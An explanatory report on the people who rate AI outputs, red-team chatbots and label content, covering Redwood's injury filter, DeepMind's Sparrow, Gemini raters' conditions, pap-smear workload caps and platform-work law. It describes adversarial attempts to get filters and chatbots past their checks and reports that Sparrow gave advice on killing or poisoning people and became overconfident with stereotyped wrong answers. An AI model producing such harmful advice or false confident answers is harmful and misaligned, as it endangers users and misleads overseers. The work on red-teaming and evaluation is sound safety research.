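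Estimates of how often harmful posts are missed depend heavily on who checks. When users appealed Facebook's decisions to leave up posts they had reported, Meta reversed about 10% of them. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 61% of the Facebook decisions it reviewed on reported hate speech, according to Courthouse News, but Meta's figure covers all kinds of posts. Neither figure shows whether a person or software made the original decision.

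Meta says that people handle all notices of illegal content, so these notices come closest to isolating human decisions. Users sent about 654,000 of them about Facebook in the first half of 2025, and Meta took no action on roughly 527,000. It received only 6,296 complaints from people who had reported content on legal grounds, and it removed the content in 2,687 of those cases. That is 43% of the complaints but about 0.5% of the notices it hadn't acted on. The true share of misses could be close to either figure, depending on how many people with a valid case never complained. Meta audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions, which would give a much better estimate, but it doesn't include the results in its report.

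## Under what conditions are AI model outputs judged?

Like content moderators, many people who rate AI outputs work for outsourcing firms under targets for speed and accuracy, but AI outputs take longer to judge than most posts. A chatbot's answer can run to hundreds of words, make a dozen factual claims and cover a subject the rater has never studied. It can also contain one dangerous instruction in otherwise polite text.

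*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to make such answers easier to judge. Its chatbot Sparrow looked up facts on the web and displayed the passage it had used beside its answer, so that raters didn't have to do their own research. For factual questions, the passage supported the answer 78% of the time. But a passage can also make a wrong answer look right. Sparrow told one user that swimming was the most fast-paced sport, at 7.88 seconds per 100 metres. The passage contained that number, but as a rating out of 10, so a rater who only checked that the number was there would have missed the error.

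DeepMind also wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, such as a ban on financial advice, and asked raters about one rule at a time. A narrow question is easier to answer, but raters may then approve responses with harms that no rule mentions. In 566 conversations where people tried to get Sparrow to do harm of any kind, the team found 19 with harms that the specific rules had not captured, including advice on how to kill or poison people.

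Other failures appear only across many answers, so a rater who reads one plausible answer can't see them. After training, Sparrow was less likely to answer that it didn't know. On questions whose correct answer was "unknown", its accuracy fell from 87% to 65%, and its wrong answers tended to follow stereotypes.

### Three failures in 100,000 outputs

As models improve, raters also have fewer failures to find. Redwood Research's filter cut the share of story continuations with an injury from 2.4% to about 0.003%, or three in 100,000. A labeler who read 100,000 filtered continuations, caught 90% of the injuries and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless continuations would report about 103 injuries, of which two or three would be real. If a second, equally accurate labeler with independent errors had to confirm each flag, nearly all the false alarms would disappear, but the two together would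 catch only 81% of the injuries.

Redwood avoided this problem by labeling 100,033 unfiltered continuations and checking which of the 2,447 that contained an injury the filter would have let through. Ziegler and colleagues tested four versions of the filter, and each let through two or three of these. They gave more weight to story openings for which the filter rejected most continuations, because the system keeps generating continuations until one passes, which gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. If the filter accepts one continuation in 20, the opening counts 20 times as much as one where it accepts them all. In AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler said that labeling each version's outputs separately would have taken four times as many labels.

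With so few failures, a handful of wrong labels can change the estimate. The filter was also trained on labels from similar contractors. If all of these contractors overlooked some kind of injury, the filter probably let it through too, and the test counted it as safe. Even some of the recorded failures were debatable. In one, a character who "didn't look so good last time" could have been injured, ill or drunk.

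Because of a misunderstanding with the contracted labeling firm, the test had no "Unsure" button, and many borderline examples were labeled "Yes".

Redwood's contractors searched for examples that would fool a filter, which took longer as the filter improved. Each example took them 13 minutes with an early version and 22 minutes after retraining. They also tended to submit doubtful cases. Labelers at first found a clear injury in only 40% of the submissions, but in 70% after the team gave the contractors feedback.

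Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* attributes the remaining borderline cases to the instructions, not the contractors. The team had asked contractors for injurious text with the lowest possible filter score, so they wrote barely recognizable injuries, and the filter never trained on the worst failures. A researcher took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes exploded and he "died instantly", and the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. More careful labeling would not have fixed this, because the contractors had done what the team asked.

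### Pay, training and agreement

Redwood and DeepMind published some details of how they prepared and checked their labelers. For Google's chatbot Gemini, similar details come mostly from the raters, many of whom work for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces in full a Guardian article for which the newspaper interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic employees. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) is the source for the accuracy requirement.

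| | Redwood's filter | Sparrow | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Unknown to the researchers, who used a labeling firm | At least the local living wage | From $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters" |
| Preparation | Written definition with examples | 5 to 10 practice tasks with explained answers | Less than a week, according to one rater |
| Required performance | Ten test items correct | 75% of comprehension checks correct | 97% accuracy |
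| Agreement between labelers | 99.6% on ordinary items, 89.8% on adversarial ones | 67% on the best of three answers | No figure |

The agreement figures come from very different tasks. Two people choosing at random among three answers would agree a third of the time. Careful raters can reasonably prefer different answers, so the 97% agreement that GlobalLogic expects would be a strange target for a task like Sparrow's, where even raters who had a university degree and had completed a tutorial agreed only two-thirds of the time.

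Pay varies more than the table shows. Stanford HAI describes a researcher who earned $100 an hour writing difficult reasoning questions for OpenAI, although he had read of contractors elsewhere who earned $1 to $2. Pay can also change suddenly. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports that the labeling firm Mercor ended a project in which contractors analyzed video for platforms like Instagram. The contractors had expected work until December, and some faced lower pay. In the experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun, quality fell when a second bonus was smaller than the first, so a pay cut could make labels worse even if the new rate is comparatively high.

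### Half the time for the same answer

One Gemini rater told the Guardian that her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15 after about six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each, sometimes more, and she began to doubt the quality of her work.

Halving the time limit cuts the time for checking facts by more than half, because reading still takes as long. Suppose a rater compares two responses of 500 words each, reads them in four minutes and finds 20 factual claims. With 30 minutes she has 78 seconds to check each claim, and with 15 minutes she has 33. Thirty-three seconds may be enough to confirm a date but not to check a drug dose against official guidance. Since an unchecked claim usually looks plausible, her errors would mostly be false claims she failed to catch.

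The instructions can also discourage checking. When the chatbot was still called Bard, Google's guidelines told raters to rely on what they knew or a quick web search and did not require a "rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. One example in the training documents asked them to assess Bard's recommended dose of a blood pressure drug.

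In December 2024, Google stopped letting Gemini raters skip prompts that were outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. This need not lead to missed problems if a specialist reads the notes, but the raters did not say whether anyone does. One rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics with no knowledge of either. Another, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, had to enter chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

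Raters also have to work out who wrote the offensive words. Under guidelines that GlobalLogic sent out in April 2025, a chatbot commits a safety violation if it introduces a slur, but not if it repeats one the user wrote. A hurried rater who reads only the answer would wrongly flag a repeated slur. Google said its hate speech policy had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception for content whose public benefit outweighs the harm, such as art or education. A rater may not be able to see the context needed to apply that exception.

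When two raters disagreed, they met to settle on a verdict. One rater said that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other" into changing the answer. Casilli, a sociologist, told the Guardian that such meetings can improve accuracy but also let confident or highly motivated people sway the result. The meetings also make the raters' final verdicts less independent, so their agreement afterwards is poor evidence of how clear the case was.

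Raters had fewer chances to ask for help before submitting a verdict. According to Fraizer, in early 2025 GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours, two weeks after union members used them to send out a survey. It later told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions. In September, it fired almost 250 people after several complained about differences in pay, AFP (2025) reports. GlobalLogic declined to comment to the Guardian or to Fraizer, and Google said Hitachi was responsible for working conditions.

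Google also told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many sources it uses to measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, biased ratings would distort Google's measurements of Gemini without training the bias into it. They could still affect users, for instance if Google relied on them to decide whether a new version was safe enough to release.

### A survey of workers in the United States

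Ten interviews can't show how common these conditions are. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) offers broader evidence from a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 longer interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Employers set an average estimated time per task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of these workers said it was often too short for accurate work.

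More than 60% of the workers skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time was too short, and a third did so frequently every week. This protects a worker's average, but it can distort the data. If workers mostly skip long answers, the finished dataset will contain too few of them, or the long answers will be judged by the workers least able to refuse them.

Some workers lose money when they take longer. A former worker for Outlier, a platform for AI training tasks, had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker earned nothing for it. Even hourly workers have a reason to hurry if their pay stops when the timer runs out.

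Only 14% of respondents found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and 15% called their training highly effective. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy, but the documents meant to help her didn't cover many of the responses she received. Employers or platforms had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, mostly without pay.

A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, which also covered people who write or evaluate search results. It measured whether workers thought they had enough time but did not test the accuracy of their verdicts. Still, a third of respondents reported regularly skipping tasks, which would affect the data even if every submitted verdict were correct.

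### People who provoke bad outputs

Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful material so that its developer can fix the weakness. They may have to play a violent extremist for hours, then record and rate what the model wrote. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing such roles carries risks that reading alone does not. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts. In a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real.

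DeepMind's surveys suggest the opposite. After tasks involving harmful language, the team asked people whether the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without such language. People who tried to make Sparrow break its rules reported a worse effect in 12 of 533 surveys (2.3%). Of the 209 raters who read and rated finished conversations, 13 (6.2%) did.

But in two pilots of Sparrow's red-teaming with 120 people, all but 14 said they hadn't encountered harmful language. Everyone could skip a topic without penalty, although raters had to read a conversation before deciding whether to skip it. In earlier research on toxic text, 62.3% of raters had reported a worse effect. Glaese and colleagues suspect that skipping and mixing harmful and harmless topics helped, but they didn't test this.

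Rachael Sawyer, one of the Gemini raters, worked under harsher conditions. She went from occasionally checking violent and sexual text to checking nothing else, with ten minutes per task. She told the Guardian that she had panic attacks and that her employer provided no mental health support. Other developers have acknowledged the risk. Pendse and colleagues cite OpenAI's advice to offer red-teamers mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent, and an Anthropic study of its red-teamers' well-being, which found that they felt positive about the work. As with moderators, this evidence doesn't establish that distress makes raters or red-teamers less accurate.

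How red-teamers are paid threatens the accuracy of their verdicts more directly. The former Outlier worker had two hours to make a model fail and was paid nothing if it didn't. Under those terms, a red-teamer who needs an hour on average, and has the same chance of succeeding in each minute, will go unpaid on 14% of her tasks. If improvements to the model raise the average to two hours, she will go unpaid on 37%. As the model improves, she gains more by reporting a borderline answer as a failure, which would add false alarms unless someone else checks her verdict. Redwood had other contractors label every submission.

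### How much of the judging do models do?

Developers began handing much of this judging to software years ago. In 2022, DeepMind used its raters' judgments to train reward models, which predict how a person would judge an answer. These models then scored the answers of its chatbot Sparrow during training, so people judged only a small sample. The same year, Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without any human labels of harmful answers. Instead, a model compared the answers using a written list of principles.

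By June 2026, AI handled half of Meta's review tasks, but that figure covers posts, and the evidence on rating work is less precise. Breaking Even, a newsletter about AI gig work that uses public sources, reported in April 2026 that general rating work was shrinking because of automation and cheaper labor abroad. Specialists in law, medicine and science could earn $45 to $250 an hour. GlobalLogic's team of Gemini raters shrank to roughly 1,500 during 2025, but the workers didn't say that models had replaced their colleagues.

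People still do this work, and a single OpenAI project can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Even research that companies want to automate needs human judges. According to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the labeling firm recruited researchers, controlled quality and provided expert review for work Anthropic published in September 2026 on AI systems that do safety research. Surge AI has an interest in emphasizing human work, but the example fits the shift towards specialists. People also still write the rules, because a model can't tell from the text alone whether Google wants to allow a repeated slur.

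Replacing human raters with models would spare people from reading the worst material. A model also doesn't get tired, skip long answers to protect its average or fear for its job. It can read 100,000 outputs to find three failures, which would be very expensive to have people do. Under current conditions, human verdicts are not hard to improve on. In the 2026 study of text labeling described earlier, language models agreed with the original human coders more often than crowd workers did.

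The main argument against replacing human labelers with a model is that a model able to check the filter's verdicts would itself be a better filter, which is why Redwood needed people. This argument is weaker when the better model is too slow or expensive to run on every output, because a developer can use it to label training examples for a cheaper filter. But the argument still applies to a company's strongest model, because no better model is available to check it.

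Two models can also share a weakness. Redwood had people label only the items on which several versions of its filter disagreed. This gave somewhat better results for the same number of labels, but it would not find a failure that all the versions missed. Some model judges are easy to influence, as in the experiment with restaurant recommendations by Chen, Zheng and colleagues. People can be misled too, but thousands of copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake.

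### Do model judges inherit human errors?

Training a model judge on human labels can remove an error that a minority of raters make, but it can also make the judge repeat a majority's error every time. Suppose raters overlook 40% of dangerous instructions that appear near the end of long answers. If the judge can recognize these instructions but can't predict which ones a rater will overlook, it will estimate a 60% chance that a rater would flag each one. If it flags whatever raters would probably flag, it will catch all of them. If raters overlook 60% instead, the same judge will catch none.

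This result depends on the cutoff. Redwood's filter rejected anything it scored as having more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, so it would have blocked these instructions in both cases. But that cutoff also made it reject about a quarter of the harmless continuations. Lowering the cutoff doesn't help if no rater reads to the end, because the labels then contain no sign of the danger.

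Human labels can also mislead a developer who uses them to test a model judge. If they are wrong at random with probability e, on acceptable and unacceptable outputs alike, a judge with true accuracy a will appear to have an accuracy of

e + a(1 − 2e)

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 98% of the time scores 93.2%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%. Both scores understate the judges' accuracy, but the better judge still ranks higher.

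Systematic errors in the raters' labels can reverse the ranking of judges. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test outputs are dangerous, and hurried raters have marked 15 of these as safe because the dangerous part comes at the end. A judge that labels all 1,000 outputs correctly scores 98.5%. A judge that stops reading where the raters did, and so misses the same 15, scores 100%. A developer who trusts the test will therefore choose the judge that misses 15% of the dangerous outputs.

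## What working conditions would make verdicts on model outputs reliable?

A developer can prevent some of these shared errors by changing how labelers work. The table lists eight possible changes, what researchers have measured about each, and its main drawback. Almost none of the measurements involved people judging whether an AI model's output was harmful.

| Change | What researchers measured | Main cost |
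|---|---|---|
| More time per item | Accuracy, for news, search results and images | More hours per item |
| Hourly pay | Accuracy, for star data | 40% more per item in that experiment |
| Shorter sessions and breaks | Accuracy, in airport screening | More staff per shift |
| More harmful items in the queue | Accuracy, in visual search | More exposure to harm |
| Limits on exposure | Well-being, in surveys | More people exposed |
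| Equal effort for every verdict | Accuracy, for emissions figures | Extra work on some items |
| Written reasons | Accuracy, for search results | A few seconds per item |
| Discussion among labelers | Agreement, for news comments | Meetings and a skilled leader |

### Time, pay and effort

A labeler needs at least enough time to read the output. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word chatbot answer takes two minutes to read, and checking a fact or rereading a doubtful sentence takes additional time. The moderators in India who reviewed 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift had 19.2 seconds for each, enough to read 80 words at that speed.

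An employer could set the time allowance by the length of the output, for example one minute per 250 words plus one minute for the verdict. A fixed two minutes would be wasted on a one-line refusal, since extra time does little to improve accuracy on items that people can judge at a glance. If the allowance applied to the day's average, labelers could still spend longer on hard items.

Hourly pay lets labelers use that time without losing money. Keeping a piece rate and fining people for errors looks impractical, since the earlier example required a fine of over $13 on a five-cent item. But hourly pay won't help much if the employer still fires people who miss a quota.

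Flagging an output should also take about as much effort as passing it. Suppose a flag takes 20 seconds longer because the labeler has to pick a rule, and labelers pass 97,000 of 100,000 outputs. Adding 20 seconds to every pass would take about 540 hours. Letting labelers flag with one click and having a second person spend two minutes picking the rule for each of the 3,000 flagged outputs would take about 100 hours. When Beck and colleagues varied this kind of effort, the errors changed but overall accuracy hardly did, so an employer would have to measure sensitivity to see the benefit.

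### The legal limit on smear tests

US law already limits how many slides cytotechnologists may examine in a day. They check cervical (Pap) smears under a microscope for abnormal cells that could be or become cancer. Their work resembles that of many content moderators because most slides are normal and the few abnormal cells are easy to overlook.

In the late 1980s, newspapers reported that laboratories were missing many cervical cancers. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, a Wall Street Journal article blamed "laboratory sweatshops" and said about one in four cancers went undetected. Laboratories were not at fault for every missed cancer, though. *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (1989) pointed out that screening had reduced deaths but had not eliminated the disease anywhere.

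Central Pathology, a California laboratory, processed about 2,600 smears a day. It required full-time staff to read 100 slides a day, more than recommended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Citing Public Safety, State Shuts Down Pap Test Lab*. The company put its error rate at about 3%, but the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smear Warning to Go to Other States* reports that state officials said it had misdiagnosed 21% of a random selection of smears.

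Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988. According to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993), it acted after several women died of cervical cancer because high-volume laboratories had wrongly reported their smears as normal. Under the resulting rules, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and anyone who examines that many must spend at least eight hours on them, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. A supervisor also sets an individual limit for each worker, which can be lower.

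The legal maximum is the same number of slides that Central Pathology required, so the cap alone would not have reduced its workload. But the rules also forbid laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target. A similar rule for labelers would have to both limit their workload and forbid employers to use the limit as a quota.

It is hard to tell whether the cap reduced misses, because the same rules also require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that staff read as normal and to test the staff's skills. If misses fell, any of these measures could be the reason.

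*Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)* used a simulation to estimate the benefit of better reading. If access to screening stayed the same, cutting missed cases from 15% to 5% would prevent invasive cancer in 66 of every 100,000 screened women. This estimate is not evidence that a cap reduces misses. The paper also modeled the risk that higher prices would keep some women from being screened. A developer faces a similar trade-off if slower labeling means it checks fewer outputs.

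Laboratories objected that a single limit ignores differences in ability. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears*, an industry spokesman called California's proposed limits arbitrary, while the head of one laboratory considered 80 to 100 slides a day reasonable. Reason reports that professional societies opposed the federal law and wanted compulsory accreditation instead. In 2013, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended a lower number, advising laboratories that use computer-assisted screening to average no more than 70 slides per person per day.

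A cap on the number of items suits smears better than chatbot outputs, which can be one sentence or several pages long. A limit on hours of judging would be fairer and harder to get around. Employers should also be able to redo work that turns out to be unreliable. The CDC, the US public health agency, notes in its advice on smear laboratory closures that rescreening old smears depends on whether records are available. A developer would need to record who labeled each output and under what conditions.

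### Short turns at the X-ray screen

Under European Union rules, airport screeners who face a steady flow of bags should normally stop looking at X-ray images after 20 minutes and not start again for at least 10. Airports can rotate them to other jobs, such as searching bags, during these pauses.

In 2016, the psychologists Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez published an analysis of four months of real airport baggage screening. Software added images of fictitious threats to some X-rays, much like check items in a labeling queue. Screeners caught fewer of these threats during long shifts with many bags per minute, and the decline began within the first ten minutes. This supports breaks during busy periods, but it doesn't show that 20 minutes is the right interval. Busy periods also don't occur at random, so other differences between busy and quiet periods may explain part of the decline.

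If a labeler judged for 20 minutes of every half hour and took half an hour for lunch, she would judge for five hours of an eight-hour day. She could spend the other two and a half hours on training, appeals and easier tasks. We don't know whether this schedule would improve her verdicts, because an output stays on her screen until she decides, whereas bags keep arriving in front of a baggage screener.

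### More harmful items or fewer?

Raising the share of harmful outputs in a queue can conflict with limiting labelers' exposure to them. If 1% of 100,000 outputs are harmful, an employer could raise the share to 10% by adding 10,000 known harmful outputs. This adds only a tenth to the workload, and experiments with rare targets suggest that labelers would miss a smaller share of the harmful outputs, at least if they receive feedback. But they would have to read 11,000 harmful outputs instead of 1,000, which may be acceptable for bad financial advice but not for descriptions of child abuse.

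UNI Global Union wants employers to limit the most disturbing content to one hour a day and five hours a week per person. A site that needs 40 hours of such review each day would then need 40 people instead of five working eight hours each. This would reduce each person's exposure but expose more people to the content. Each reviewer would also get less practice with it, which might make them less accurate.

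In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, distress was clearly higher only among moderators who saw distressing content every day, and UNI's limit would still allow daily exposure. But the survey measured how often people saw such content, not for how long, so it can't show whether an hour on each of five days is better than five hours on one day. Blurring that labelers can remove is another option, though the evidence that it protects them is weak.

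### Asking labelers for evidence

Requiring workers to give written reasons for their answers has improved accuracy in at least one large experiment. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers only gave an answer, while others also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Both groups earned five cents per page.

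| | Answer only | Answer and quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Seconds per page, experienced workers | 27 | 29 |

The team ignored the quotations in calculating these figures, so the requirement to provide one seems to have helped by itself. Workers may have read more closely, or careless ones may have avoided the task. The times are for workers who completed at least 20 pages, about 8% of the total, and even they took longer to get used to providing quotations.

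McDonnell and colleagues also used the quotations to filter answers. When they kept only the answers of workers who had quoted similar passages, the accuracy of the combined answers rose from 92% to 96%. With harmful outputs, similar quotations would show that two labelers had found the same dangerous passage.

A labeler who flags an output can quote the sentence that breaks a rule, but no single sentence proves that an output is safe. If the form required a quotation only for flags, passing an output would again be easier than flagging it. The form could instead ask every labeler to quote the most worrying passage and say whether it breaks a rule. If someone's quotations nearly always came from the first paragraph, the employer would have reason to suspect that she wasn't reading to the end. No experiment has tested this with harmful outputs.

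### Discussing difficult cases

Labelers can also learn from one another. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired two groups of four people to label almost 12,000 news comments for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage. The labelers helped improve the definitions during training, then met online every week with a researcher to discuss difficult examples. They earned at least $15 an hour and initially had to label at least 30 comments an hour, which allowed an average of up to two minutes each.

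The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. Alpha averaged 0.248 higher than in a similar dataset that crowd workers had labeled without discussion. The difference was larger for curiosity (0.625 versus 0.193) than for constructiveness (0.435 versus 0.314).

The team also selected and trained its labelers more carefully, so discussion may not be the reason they agreed more. Better agreement also doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy, since people who meet every week can pick up each other's mistakes. Still, the labelers kept finding new problems with the definitions weeks after they had started, which suggests that training before the job isn't enough.

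Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow and expensive. Each labeler spent seven hours on training and practice before starting, and a skilled person had to lead the meetings for weeks. The labelers said hostile comments were less draining when mixed with kinder ones.

A team could keep its verdicts independent by having each person submit one before the discussion and saving it even if she later changes her mind. One Gemini rater described a colleague bullying another into changing an answer. Saving the first verdicts would at least have left a record of the original disagreement.

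### What slower work costs

Judging 100,000 outputs at 19.2 seconds each takes about 533 hours, or 67 person-days of eight hours. At two minutes each, it takes 3,333 hours. If labelers also judge for only five hours a day, the work takes 667 person-days, ten times as many.

At $15 an hour for the full eight-hour day, the quick verdicts cost $8,000 and the slow ones $80,000. The slow ones cost $50,000 if labelers do other useful work during the remaining three hours of each day.

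An employer could instead use the extra money to buy several quick verdicts per output. Suppose that hurried labelers catch 75% of harmful outputs and careful ones catch 90%. If the hurried labelers make independent errors, a majority vote of five misses 10.4% of harmful outputs. That is almost as accurate as one careful labeler, for $40,000. But if they all miss the same 15% of harmful outputs, as in the earlier example of labelers who stop reading too soon, their majority vote misses about 16.2%.

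Before paying for more time, a team should therefore find out whether its hurried labelers miss the same items. It could have five of them judge the same 100 harmful check items. If their errors are independent, there will probably be no item that all five miss. In the example with shared errors, all five would miss about 15 of the same items.

### When a fast first pass helps

Another way to save money is to judge everything quickly and have careful labelers review only the flagged outputs. This takes fewer hours than judging everything slowly if

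time for the first pass < time for a slow verdict × (1 − share flagged)

If a first verdict takes 19.2 seconds and a careful review of each flagged output takes two minutes, the method saves time as long as the first pass flags less than 84% of outputs. If long answers raise the time for a first verdict to 90 seconds, the first pass must flag less than 25%.

The next table assumes that 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are harmful, that hurried and careful labelers both normally label 98% of harmless outputs correctly, and that the two groups make independent errors.

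| | Person-days | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast verdict on everything | 67 | 250 | 1,980 |
| Fast pass, slow review of flags | 85 | 325 | 40 |
| Fast pass that flags anything doubtful, slow review of flags | 165 | 145 | 276 |
| Slow verdict on everything | 667 | 100 | 1,980 |

Reviewing the flags removes nearly all the false alarms but increases misses from 250 to 325. The reviewers never see the 250 harmful outputs that the first pass missed, and they wrongly clear another 75.

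First-pass labelers catch more harmful outputs if they flag anything they have doubts about. In the third row, their ability to tell harmful outputs from acceptable ones is unchanged, but they catch 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag about 14% of the acceptable ones. Only 145 harmful outputs then get through, for a quarter of the cost of judging everything slowly. However, flagging doubts doesn't help when labelers never read the dangerous passage. A model judge could make the first pass cheaper, but reviewers would not see the outputs it missed either.

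Smear laboratories re-examine some of the slides they have read as normal, and a labeling team could do the same with outputs it has passed. This would give a good estimate of how many harmful outputs get through, but it would catch few of them. In the second row, slowly reviewing a random 10% of the passed outputs would take about 65 person-days and find only 22 or 23 of the 250 misses.

McDonnell and colleagues had people review every verdict, so the reviewers could correct both kinds of error. They report a final accuracy of 96% with four reviewers per page and 85% with one. They also report that reviewers corrected 82% of the first worker's errors without adding new ones. That implies a final accuracy of 96%, so the 82% figure appears to apply to four reviewers, and an employer shouldn't expect a single reviewer to correct as many errors.

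### A test that any labeling team can run

A team can test its own working conditions with check items, using the same guideline and form as in normal work, instead of guessing how far results from web pages or star data apply. Careful readers would first label the items without a time limit, discuss their disagreements, and set aside any items they still disagree on. The set should include long outputs with the violation near the end, because a time limit that causes many errors in normal work might cause few on an easy set.

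To test the effect of pace, the team could have each labeler work through one batch at 19.2 seconds per item and another at two minutes per item. The team should randomly assign items to batches and randomize which pace comes first, so that neither practice nor difficulty favors one pace. To test the effect of fatigue, the team could give each labeler the items in a different random order and compare verdicts from the start and end of the session.

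Pay is harder to vary within one person because a labeler who has just earned more may resent earning less, so it is better to assign people at random to hourly pay or a piece rate with similar expected earnings. The team should count skipped items and report how many people quit each group. If the most careful people left the piece-rate group, comparing only those who stayed would exaggerate how much a piece rate harms each person's verdicts.

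The number of check items depends on how small a change the team wants to detect. As in the test for drift during a shift, about 100 verdicts on unacceptable items under each condition give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75%. The same chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 98% to 96% requires about 1,140 verdicts on acceptable items under each condition. At two minutes each, the 1,240 verdicts for one condition take about 41 hours, or about two hours for each of 20 labelers. These numbers are minimums because verdicts from the same person or on the same item tend to be similar.

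The team should report sensitivity and specificity separately for each condition, because overall accuracy could hide differences between conditions. It can then work out what better verdicts cost. If the slow pace raises sensitivity from 75% to 90%, judging all 100,000 outputs slowly catches 150 more harmful ones and takes 600 more person-days. Each additional harmful output caught takes four person-days, which cost $480. A developer might pay this to catch instructions for a weapon but not a mild insult.

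### UNI's eight protocols

UNI Global Union and its affiliates have written eight protocols for safer moderation. The protocols are meant to protect workers, and UNI did not test how they affect verdicts. The last column is therefore an inference from the evidence on working conditions.

| Protocol | Main demands | Possible effect on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exposure | Time limits; blurring, grayscale or excerpts | Unclear, since blurring and excerpts can hide evidence |
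| Better performance measures | No quotas for the worst material; evaluation by people | Less reason to hurry |
| Health and safety training | Paid training before exposure, repeated every year | Probably small, since it doesn't teach the content rules |
| Long-term support | Counselling, including for 24 months after a contract ends | Unknown |
| Secure jobs and living wages | Permanent contracts with benefits | Less dependence on bonuses; more experienced staff |
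| Elected safety committees | Regular audits and worker feedback | Workers can report unrealistic targets |
| Protection for migrants | Work permits that don't depend on one employer | Less fear of questioning a rule |
| Union rights | Recognition and collective bargaining | Workers can negotiate the pace |

The second protocol is the most likely to improve accuracy. It would remove quotas for the worst material and any performance measure that discourages moderators from blurring content. UNI cites emergency dispatchers in the United States and Germany, who have no productivity targets when they return to work after a critical incident.

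Some protocols could improve well-being without changing any labels. In UNI's survey, complaints about mental health were half as common among people who said they had received adequate training. Employers who train people well may also treat them better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the training itself helped.

### What the law requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers people who work in the EU through digital labor platforms. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published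 a draft the day before the deadline. They add that the EU's Court of Justice can fine late countries.

Under the directive, the law presumes that a platform employs the people whose work it controls, unless the platform proves otherwise. This could give some crowd workers a minimum wage, though it would not require hourly pay.

Other provisions could affect accuracy. A worker can ask a platform to review an automated decision to withhold her pay, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a person may decide to close her account. If labelers can successfully challenge a wrong audit, they have less reason to copy the auditor's mistakes. Platforms must also let workers contact one another privately, which could help them find out what an unclear rule means.

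The directive comes closest to limiting pace where it bans automated systems that put "undue pressure" on platform workers. A court might apply this ban to a target of 19.2 seconds per item, but the directive sets no numerical limit. The ban also protects only workers who legally count as employees.

The directive applies only to work performed in the EU, so it does not cover moderators in Kenya or India, even if they review posts for European users. It protects people whom a platform hires through an intermediary, but an ordinary outsourcing firm with its own office and salaried staff may not count as a digital labor platform.

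The International Labour Organization's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) could reach more countries. The United Nations agency adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8. The convention covers online data labeling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The United States, where many AI raters work, voted against it.

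The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect 12 months after the second ratification, so it can't be in force before June 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. Countries that ratify it must give platform workers the right to leave a situation they reasonably believe poses an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. The convention also requires platforms to explain, on request, automated decisions that significantly harm a worker's access to work.

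The convention, like the directive, applies to digital labor platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that workers at conventional companies may face similar automated control but have different safeguards. The convention does not limit pace or workload, and negotiators ran out of time to finish a separate recommendation with more detailed guidance.

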